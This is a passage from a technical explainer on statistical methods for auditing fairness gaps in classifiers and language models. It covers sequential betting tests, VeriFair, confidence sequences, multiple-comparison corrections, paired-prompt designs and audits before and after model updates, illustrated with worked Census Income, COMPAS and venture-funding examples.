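This solves the problem of the unknown common rate. For any given result, the ratio with 30% on top and the ratio with 20% on top add up to 2, because 25% is the average. If both groups share a rate, whatever it is, and the first ratio has an expected value of $a$, the second has an expected value of $2-a$. The two people are independent, so the expected payoff is

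$$a(2-a) = 1 - (1-a)^2 \le 1.$$

The expected payoff is 0.996 for the fair system that approves 50% of both groups, the case where the earlier likelihood ratio was misleading. A poor choice of the two suspected rates makes the test slower to detect a disparity but never raises its type I error.

Turner and colleagues point out that the E-variables from Wald's test grow more slowly than theirs. The difference is slight for the gaps auditors usually look for. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0134 per pair with their method and 0.0133 with Wald's. The difference is large only for extreme disparities, such as rates of 90% and 10%, where the averages are 0.74 and 0.51.

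The more useful property for auditors may be that evidence from different audits can be multiplied. If one regulator's audit ends with a value of 5, and that result leads another regulator to run a new audit that ends with 6, the combined value is 30, which is enough to reject equality at the 5% level. Fisher's method for combining p-values wouldn't be valid here, since the second audit took place only because of the first. Turner and colleagues give the example of SWEPIS, a clinical trial that ended early because of harm in one group. The investigators had abandoned the sampling plan their p-value depended on, so it's hard to say how strong the evidence was. With an E-variable, they would have been justified in stopping after the same number of events.

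### VeriFair

A sequential method can also work with bounds on the rates themselves and stop when they settle the question. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, built such a tool, VeriFair. Its user supplies a classifier, a *population model* that generates random people, and a fairness condition, for example that the minority's selection rate is at least 80% of the majority's. VeriFair then repeats four steps:

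1. Draw another person from each group and record the classifier's decisions.
2. Calculate a margin of error for each group's rate.
3. Combine the two rates and margins into an interval for the quantity in the fairness condition.
4. Stop if the whole interval is on one side of the limit. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The second step needs a margin that remains valid when the data determine the stopping time. With error probability $\delta$ for each rate and natural logarithms unless marked otherwise, it is

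$$m(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac35\log(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac59\log(24/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term under the root widens the margin so that the bound holds however many times the auditor checks the data. This term grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, so the margin still shrinks to zero.

The third step uses a short list of rules. Here $E$ stands for a positive estimate and $m$ for its margin:

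| Quantity | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or difference | $E_1 \pm E_2$ | $m_1 + m_2$ |
| Inverse, if $E > m$ | $1/E$ | $\dfrac{m}{E(E-m)}$ |
| Product | $E_1E_2$ | $E_1m_2 + E_2m_1 + m_1m_2$ |

The error probabilities add in every case. The first rule is the sum bound. Bounding a ratio takes two steps, first bounding the inverse of one rate and then the product of that inverse and the other rate.

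In the Census Income example, with 1,000 inputs per group and 95% confidence overall, $\delta$ is 0.025 and each margin is 8.0 points. The margin for the gap is 16.0 points, compared with 9.4 for the sum of two Hoeffding margins, which are valid only at a fixed sample size. The interval for the gap runs from 3.2 to 35.2 points, so it rules out equality but doesn't show that the gap exceeds 5 points. For the ratio of the two rates, the rules give 0.32 plus or minus 0.52. The upper end is 0.84, so even an estimate this low doesn't yet show that the ratio is below four-fifths. VeriFair would need about 130 more inputs per group to decide.

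These wide margins matter less when samples are quick to generate. Bastani and colleagues tested a neural network that recognises hand-drawn sketches of dogs. Two other networks generated the sketches, one trained on drawings from the United States and the other on drawings from elsewhere. The recognition rate for foreign sketches had to be at least 85% of the rate for American ones. With an error probability of one in 100,000, VeriFair reached a decision after 14,000 samples. With one in 10 billion, it took 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. A much smaller error probability requires relatively few extra samples because the margin depends on it only through its logarithm.

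A true ratio close to the limit increases the running time far more. The true ratio in this test was about 0.59, and Bastani and colleagues also tried limits from 0.55 to 0.65, with an error probability of one in 100,000. VeriFair took 84 hours at a limit of 0.60, and they gave up after 96 hours at 0.59. On a separate set of 39 small programs, all with an error probability of one in 10 billion, the number of samples ranged from about 4,800 to 524,000.

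If the true value is exactly at the limit, no amount of sampling can settle which side it is on. Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 in all other cases, except for ratios whose true denominator is zero. TestSGD always stops, but when the true value is near the tolerance, its verdict is little better than chance. Since VeriFair's margins are valid at any time, an auditor with a limited budget could end a run early and report the result as undecided.

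VeriFair weakens the case for avoiding hypothesis tests that Zhang and Wang made three years later. It is a sequential procedure that gives a verdict with a stated error probability, and it adds the margins of two estimates to get the margin for their difference, as TestSGD does.

### Valid on one date or on every date

Systems in use need continuous monitoring, which updates the interval for the gap after every new decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees a monitor can give. A *pointwise* guarantee means that at any given time, the current interval contains the true value with 95% probability. A *uniform* guarantee means that with 95% probability, every interval the monitor ever produces contains the true value. Statisticians call a series of intervals with the uniform guarantee a *confidence sequence*.

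A pointwise interval is valid for each report if a company must report its gap every 31 December. But if the regulator intervenes the first time an interval excludes the tolerance, only the uniform guarantee limits the chance of a false intervention, because pointwise intervals will almost surely miss the true gap at some time.

For a system with constant rates, the pointwise margin of Cano and colleagues is Hoeffding's. Their uniform margin after $t$ decisions is

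$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1\,\bigl[2\log(\pi\log t/\sqrt6) + \log(2/\delta)\bigr]}{t}}.$$

The formula bounds one rate, so an auditor who wants the gap still has to add two bounds. Henzinger and colleagues avoid the addition by pairing the groups' decisions, as in the betting game. Each pair has a difference of −1, 0 or 1, and the average difference estimates the gap, so one bound is enough. If one group's decisions arrive faster than the other's, the monitor stores only the counts of the extra decisions and later recreates a random order for those decisions, which saves memory without affecting the statistics. In their experiments, each update took less than a millisecond.

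Applied to the Census Income example, with 1,000 inputs per group and 95% confidence, the published formulas give these margins for the gap:

| Method | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two margins, Cano and colleagues | 9.4 points | 19.6 points |
| One margin for paired differences, Henzinger and colleagues | 8.6 points | 18.9 points |
| Sum of two margins, VeriFair | | 16.0 points |

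The estimated gap is 19.2 points, so the first uniform margin is too wide to rule out equality. Pairing helps little because the bound for paired differences ignores the independence of the two groups. Hoeffding's inequality for the difference accounts for that independence and gives a pointwise margin of 6.1 points.

Most of the width in the uniform column comes from using bounds that ignore the observed rates. The auditor can construct a confidence sequence from bets instead, by playing a separate game against every candidate gap and keeping the candidates against which the sceptic hasn't yet become rich. A convenient version averages the sceptic's wealth over many possible bets. In large samples, its margin is approximately

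$$\frac1n\sqrt{(n\sigma^2+\rho)\,\log\frac{n\sigma^2+\rho}{\rho\,\alpha^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$ and $\rho$ is a number the auditor chooses in advance to make the sequence narrowest around a particular sample size. In the Census Income example, with $\rho$ at 36, the margin at 1,000 inputs is 5.1 points. The fixed-sample Wald margin is 3.3, so the freedom to stop at any time makes the interval about 55% wider.

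### The cost in sample size

The table shows roughly how many inputs per group an auditor would need to establish that the gap in the Census Income example exceeds a tolerance, if the true rates are 28.3% and 9.1%. The first row gives the number needed for 80% power, and the second gives an average number.

| Method | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 17 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample one-sided 5% test | 90 | 3,650 |
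| Betting, with the best constant bet | 110 | 4,300 |
| VeriFair, 95% confidence | 1,270 | 55,000 |
| Sum of two uniform margins, Cano and colleagues | 1,950 | 89,000 |

The betting test needs only slightly more inputs here than the fixed-sample test, though learning the bet would add to its total. The fixed-sample figures also understate how many inputs that test would need in practice, because the auditor has to know the gap in advance to choose the right sample size. An auditor who planned for a gap just above 17 points would collect thousands of inputs even if the true gap were 40 points, whereas a sequential test would stop early.

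VeriFair needs about 12 times as many inputs as the betting test, because it adds the groups' margins and uses a bound that ignores the observed rates. But it can also conclude that a gap is acceptable, which the betting test can't do, so an auditor may well prefer it when samples take only computing time. If each observation is a person's loan application, though, needing 12 times as many could make the audit infeasible.

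## Searching many groups, and samples that are not independent

Most of the bounds and tests described so far assume that the auditor chose the two groups before seeing the data and that each decision is independent of the others. Many audits break one or both assumptions. TestSGD compares hundreds of groups and reports the largest gaps, and audits of language models often reuse a few prompts with different names.

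### The largest of 876 gaps

For their film-review model, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 876 rule sets, each a combination of words such as "european" and "young". The highest score was the 6.6 points discussed earlier. At the rates that produced that score, TestSGD stops after about 1,530 inputs per group, when the standard error of the gap is 1.80 points.

Suppose that the model treats all 876 groups exactly like everyone else, so that every estimated gap is sampling error. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them stay within $x$ standard errors of zero is

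$$\bigl(2\Phi(x) - 1\bigr)^k.$$

Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest gap. For 876 groups, $x$ is 3.36, or 6.1 points. In a single run, the largest measured gap for a model with no true gaps would typically be about 6 points, and it would be 6.6 points or more about a fifth of the time.

The sum bound puts the top gap between 1.6 and 11.6 points, which seems to rule out equality. But that bound is valid only for a group chosen in advance. Its 5-point margin is 2.77 standard errors, and the more groups the auditor searches, the likelier it is that at least one estimate strays further:

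| Groups searched | Typical largest gap by chance | Chance that a 5-point margin misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 5% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 43% |
| 876 | 6.1 points | 99% |
| 13,282 | 7.3 points | Almost 100% |

The last row is the number of rule sets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on their model of violent crime.

Their published results are averages of three runs, but they don't specify what they averaged. If they averaged the top scores of the three runs, chance alone would produce about 6 points. If they averaged each group's scores and then ranked the groups, chance errors would partly cancel, and the typical largest gap would be 3.9 points. A score of 6.6 would then be far too large for the search to explain. The second method seems more likely, since each published score comes with one rule set and one pair of rates.

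Overlap between groups also lowers the figure. TestSGD creates its text inputs by swapping one sensitive term for another, so many of the 876 groups contain the same reviews with only that term changed. Their estimates therefore tend to be too high or too low together. If the 876 groups varied only as much as 100 independent ones, the typical largest gap in one run would be 4.9 points.

### The Bonferroni correction and its price

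The *Bonferroni correction* applies the union bound to the whole search. With $k$ groups, each interval gets an error probability of $\alpha/k$, so the chance that any of them misses the true value is at most $\alpha$, however much the groups overlap. For 876 groups and 95% confidence overall, each interval extends 4.02 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In the film-review example, 4.02 standard errors is 7.3 points, so a score of 6.6 from a single run would not rule out equality.

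The required sample size grows with the square of the multiplier. At rates of 50%, the Wald interval for one difference needs 769 inputs per group for a 5-point margin. With the correction, it needs 1,576 for ten groups, 2,423 for 100 and 3,240 for 876. The increase slows as groups are added, and going from 876 groups to 13,282 raises the required size by only about a third. The normal approximation is less reliable this far from the centre of the curve, so Clopper–Pearson limits are safer for small groups.

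*Holm's method*, which Wang lists beside Bonferroni's, compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/k$, the next with $\alpha/(k-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method and never rejects fewer hypotheses.

A tool that generates its own inputs can instead search first and then draw a new sample for the winning group alone, which is more efficient. Because the new sample wasn't used to choose the group, the ordinary margin is valid again. Another 1,530 inputs per group would probably have shown whether the 6.6 points came from the search.

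### Bounding every group at once

Bonferroni's correction takes no account of overlap, so it is wasteful when groups share many members. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to estimate how much the search really adds. They define a group's disparity as its rate minus a target, such as the rate for the whole population. To get a lower bound for every group's disparity, they do the following:

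1. Resample the audit data with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the new disparity exceeds the original estimate, measured roughly in standard errors.
3. Keep only the largest of these excesses.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the largest excesses stay below.
5. Subtract that many standard errors from each group's original estimate.

When groups overlap, their errors rise and fall together in the resamples, which keeps the largest excess down. Very small groups would make the procedure unstable, so the method gives much wider bounds to groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%.

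In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with the stated probability, so the auditor can look through the groups, pick the worst and report its bound. The guarantee also covers some infinite collections of groups, such as all possible age ranges. The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations of 90% bounds, all the bounds held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 200 records and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The failure rate with 200 records was therefore up to 19%, nearly twice the stated 10%, although Cherian and Candès call the shortfall minimal.

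They applied the method to COMPAS. With 90% confidence, Black defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same rating. The bootstrap re-estimates the white defendants' rate in every resample, so the bound accounts for the error that Tang and colleagues left out.

An auditor looking for warnings may accept some false ones. For this purpose, Cherian and Candès control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that the auditor flagged wrongly. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

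$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and flags the first $k$ groups, where $q$ is the permitted share. With $q$ at 10%, they searched combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. This rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS had rated as high risk. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25, and among Black defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones. An audit by race alone would have missed the role of age. The 10% is an average over many audits, so it doesn't tell the court how many of these particular flags are false.

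### Several streams of data

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, extend betting tests to $k$ streams of data, such as one for each demographic group. Their null hypothesis is that the system works as intended in every stream. A sceptic plays a separate game against each stream, and the auditor combines her winnings by one of four rules. The last two columns show how the bound on the average stopping time grows when there are many streams and $\alpha$ is small:

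| Rule | Reject when | One stream deviates | All streams deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The largest wealth reaches $k/\alpha$ | $\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln k$ | $\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln k$ |
| Average | The average wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ | $\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln k$ | $\ln(1/\alpha)$ |
| Product | The product reaches $1/\alpha$ | $\ln(1/\alpha) + k\ln k$ | $\tfrac1k\ln(1/\alpha)$ |
| Balanced | The mean of the average and the product reaches $1/\alpha$ | $\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln k$ | $\tfrac1k\ln(1/\alpha)$ |

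Multiplying lets weak evidence from many streams build up quickly, but if only one stream deviates, the losses on all the others reduce the product. The balanced rule does nearly as well as the better of the two in either case.

In a simulation with 250 streams and $\alpha$ at 1%, when only a few streams deviated, the product rule had not rejected after 1,000 steps, while the other three rules rejected well before that. When 75% of the streams deviated, the product and balanced rules were the fastest, rejecting within about 50 steps. Bharti and colleagues also tested a medical image classifier on ten combinations of scan type and body part. Its predictions were off by at least 5 points on average in eight of them, and the product and balanced rules were again the fastest.

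With independent streams, all four rules keep the type I error at or below $\alpha$ at any stopping time. The product and balanced rules lose this guarantee if groups share members. Suppose two streams contain the same people, each outcome is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the sceptic bets 0.5 on both. Each step multiplies the product by $1.5^2$ or $0.5^2$, which averages 1.25, so the product grows on average even though the null hypothesis is true. For overlapping groups, the auditor should use the average or Bonferroni rule.

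A rejection shows that at least one stream deviates, but it usually doesn't show which one. The Bonferroni rule is the exception, since the auditor can identify any stream whose own wealth has reached $k/\alpha$.

### Choosing groups during the audit

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose the groups and the sample size during the audit. Before each observation, the auditor uses the results so far to pick any subgroup above a minimum size, which was 5% of the population in their experiments. The auditor then draws a case from that subgroup and scores the system's answer. The null hypothesis is that the system's success rate is at least $q$ in every such subgroup.

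In the simplest version, the evidence is Wald's likelihood ratio for some lower success rate against $q$. If $q$ is 83% and the lower rate is 70%, each failure multiplies the evidence by $0.30/0.17 = 1.76$ and each success by $0.70/0.83 = 0.84$. If the null hypothesis is true, the evidence can't grow on average, because every subgroup the auditor could pick has a success rate of at least 83%. Six failures in a row raise the evidence above 20, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

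This search needs no Bonferroni correction because the auditor chooses each subgroup before seeing the answer. TestSGD, by contrast, chooses its top group with the same data it then uses to measure the gap.

A second test can show that the system passed. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups that fail the threshold within a set budget of observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, a valid test's chance of correctly certifying a pass cannot exceed its permitted error rate. The reliability of a pass also depends on how the auditor searches. In their simulations, auditors who sampled evenly from known subgroups often passed systems with a built-in failure.

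An auditor who already knew the weak subgroup could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. Adaptive auditors who didn't know it needed more observations, but they found failures more often than auditors with a fixed plan. In a real test, the system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing which category a case belonged to.

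Zhou and colleagues test a success rate against a threshold, not a gap between two groups. One could extend the betting game with a tolerance in the same way, by having the auditor choose before each pair which two groups to compare.

### Inputs generated from existing records

TestSGD generates an input from tabular data by picking an existing record and raising or lowering one non-sensitive attribute by 1, or by 0.01 if the attribute is a decimal. The margin that Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate covers the error from sampling these generated inputs, but not the error that arises because the original records are themselves a sample of people.

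If the small changes rarely alter the model's decision, $n$ inputs generated from $m$ records give a rate with a variance of about

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac1m + \frac1n\right).$$

The tool can make $1/n$ arbitrarily small, but $1/m$ stays the same. Averaging over three runs doesn't reduce $1/m$ either, because all three use the same records.

The problem is worst for German Credit, a dataset with only 600 records. The highest score there was 21.9 points, for women aged 60 to 69, with rates of 72.5% and 50.6%. The tool's minimum group size is 5% of the records, or 30 people. At these rates the tool stops at about 1,380 inputs per group, so it would use each person in a group of 30 about 46 times. The tool stops when its own margin reaches 5 points, but the 95% margin for the difference would be about 17 points including the error in the records.

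The records are also the model's training data, so the model may treat new people differently. For text, the tool replaces a term with another from the same category, turning "I am a lesbian" into "I am a gay". The margin doesn't measure how often real users would write such a sentence.

### Prompts that differ only in a name

Audits of language models often send the same prompt twice and change only the name. The two decisions are then related, because a strong application tends to succeed under either name. The variance of the gap gains a third term:

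$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_1) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_1, \hat p_2)$$

The *covariance* is positive when the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, and the errors then partly cancel in the difference. Suppose that an auditor submits 200 different applications, each under name A and again under name B:

| | Approved as B | Refused as B |
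|---|---|---|
| **Approved as A** | 70 | 20 |
| **Refused as A** | 8 | 102 |

The approval rates are 45% and 39%, a gap of 6 points. Only the 28 applications with different results contribute to the gap. If $b$ applications succeed only as A and $c$ only as B, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.9 from the formula for independent samples. The 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points instead of −3.7 to 15.7.

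*McNemar's test*, which Wang recommends for paired yes-or-no outcomes, replaces the two-proportion z-test. If the names make no difference, each of the 28 changed decisions is equally likely to favour A or B, so

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20-8}{\sqrt{28}} = 2.27,$$

with a p-value of 0.023. The exact binomial version gives 0.036. The two-sample test gives a $z$ of 1.22 and a p-value of 0.22, so it would miss the difference.

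Wald's pairing method also discards pairs with matching results, but it pairs unrelated people. With these approval rates, about 98 of 200 random pairs, instead of 28, would have different results, and the extra 70 would add only noise. The sum bound is still valid for paired prompts, but its margin is 13.7 points, compared with 5.1 for the paired interval.

### Repeated templates and names

If an auditor writes 10 prompt templates and fills each one in 100 ways, Wang warns, the 1,000 results are not 1,000 independent observations. A standard approximation for a single rate is

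$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of results per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the 1,000 results are worth about 92 independent ones, and the margin at a rate of 50% rises from 3.1 points to 10.2. Filling each template in 10,000 ways would raise the effective number only to 100. The auditor needs more templates.

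The loss can be smaller for a gap than for a single rate. If the auditor uses every template for both groups, a template that makes approval more likely for everyone raises both rates, so its effect on the gap largely cancels out. The loss then depends on how much the gap varies from template to template. A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this variation by resampling whole templates instead of single results.

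Names can form clusters too. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models act as venture investors and decide how much money to put into a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Each run had 5,400 calls but only 36 names. For one model, GPT-4.1, the extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations within a year. Facchini tested nine such changes and applied Holm's correction:

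| Change within a year | p-value, calls treated as independent | p-value, clustered by name |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money for elite education | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Extra money for French names | Below 0.001 | 0.131 |

With clustering, none of the nine changes is individually significant, but a joint test of all nine still is significant (p = 0.005). The first column can support a claim about these 36 names. But to claim that the model now treats French founders differently in general, an auditor has to use the number of names as the sample size, and Facchini used only six French names.

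### Before and after an update

When a company updates a model, an auditor may want to know whether the gap between groups has narrowed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study audits that run the old and new models on the same people. They subtract the old model's absolute gap from the new model's and average the result over ten reporting periods.

Pairing doesn't always help here. If the gap runs in the same direction for both models, positively correlated errors partly cancel in the comparison. If the update has reversed the gap, taking absolute values turns the subtraction into an addition, so the errors reinforce each other.

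Estimates of small absolute gaps are biased upward, which can also make an audit understate an increase in the gap. In one example, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points, with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other in each period. Sampling error inflates the old model's estimated gap by 1.99 points on average but the new model's by only 0.04, so the estimated increase averages 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods reduces the random variation by about two thirds but leaves this bias unchanged. A 95% bootstrap interval contained the true change in only 12% of simulated audits.

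The choice of bootstrap also affected the verdicts. The *percentile* interval is the ordinary bootstrap interval described earlier, and the *basic* interval is its mirror image around the estimate, so both have the same width. Ceross and Zhu compared them in 2,000 simulated audits, each with 1,250 people per period. An audit reached a conclusion if it could show that the gap in true positive rates had risen by more than half a point, fallen by more than half a point, or changed by no more than half a point.

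| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Undecided | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval led to five times as many conclusions as the percentile interval, but about 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile interval. In 13 audits it wrongly indicated that the update had reduced the gap. A company that chose the method that produced conclusions most often would choose the less reliable one.

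Ceross and Zhu also tried combining Clopper–Pearson intervals for each group's rate using a union bound, as the sum bound does. The resulting interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the rates. In the three controlled settings for which they give full results, its coverage was 100%, but all 6,000 audits were undecided.

### A different population or a different model

Every bound describes the population the sample came from. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and unchanged models on US census records from 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. The models and their predictions were the same in both calculations. Updating raised the false positive rate for Black people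 with either weighting, even though the unweighted gap shrank.

A bound also describes only the system that produced the decisions. Facchini's audit made 248,400 calls, in runs in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. By the second run, the providers had retired two of the four models used in the first, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its pattern of preferences had changed. The prompts were identical to the byte, so they can't explain the change. The first run didn't record which model version had answered, and the outputs alone can't show whether the provider had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

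All of the models favoured founders from elite universities in every run on the original pitch, but the form of this preference changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about 9,000 euros more. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the preference had shrunk.

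Users can't reliably tell from a model's name whether the model has changed. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog. Providers promised at most six months' notice before retiring a model, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider promised six months but gave three. Facchini therefore recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and a version record with every response so that users can tell when it has changed.

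Showing that a gap has changed takes more data than showing that it exists. The change is the difference between two gaps, so it involves four estimated rates. With independent samples of the same size, the variance of the change is twice that of a single gap, so each of the two audits needs about twice as many observations to detect a 5-point change as a single audit needs to detect a 5-point gap. Using the same prompts in both audits pairs the results, which can reduce this number.
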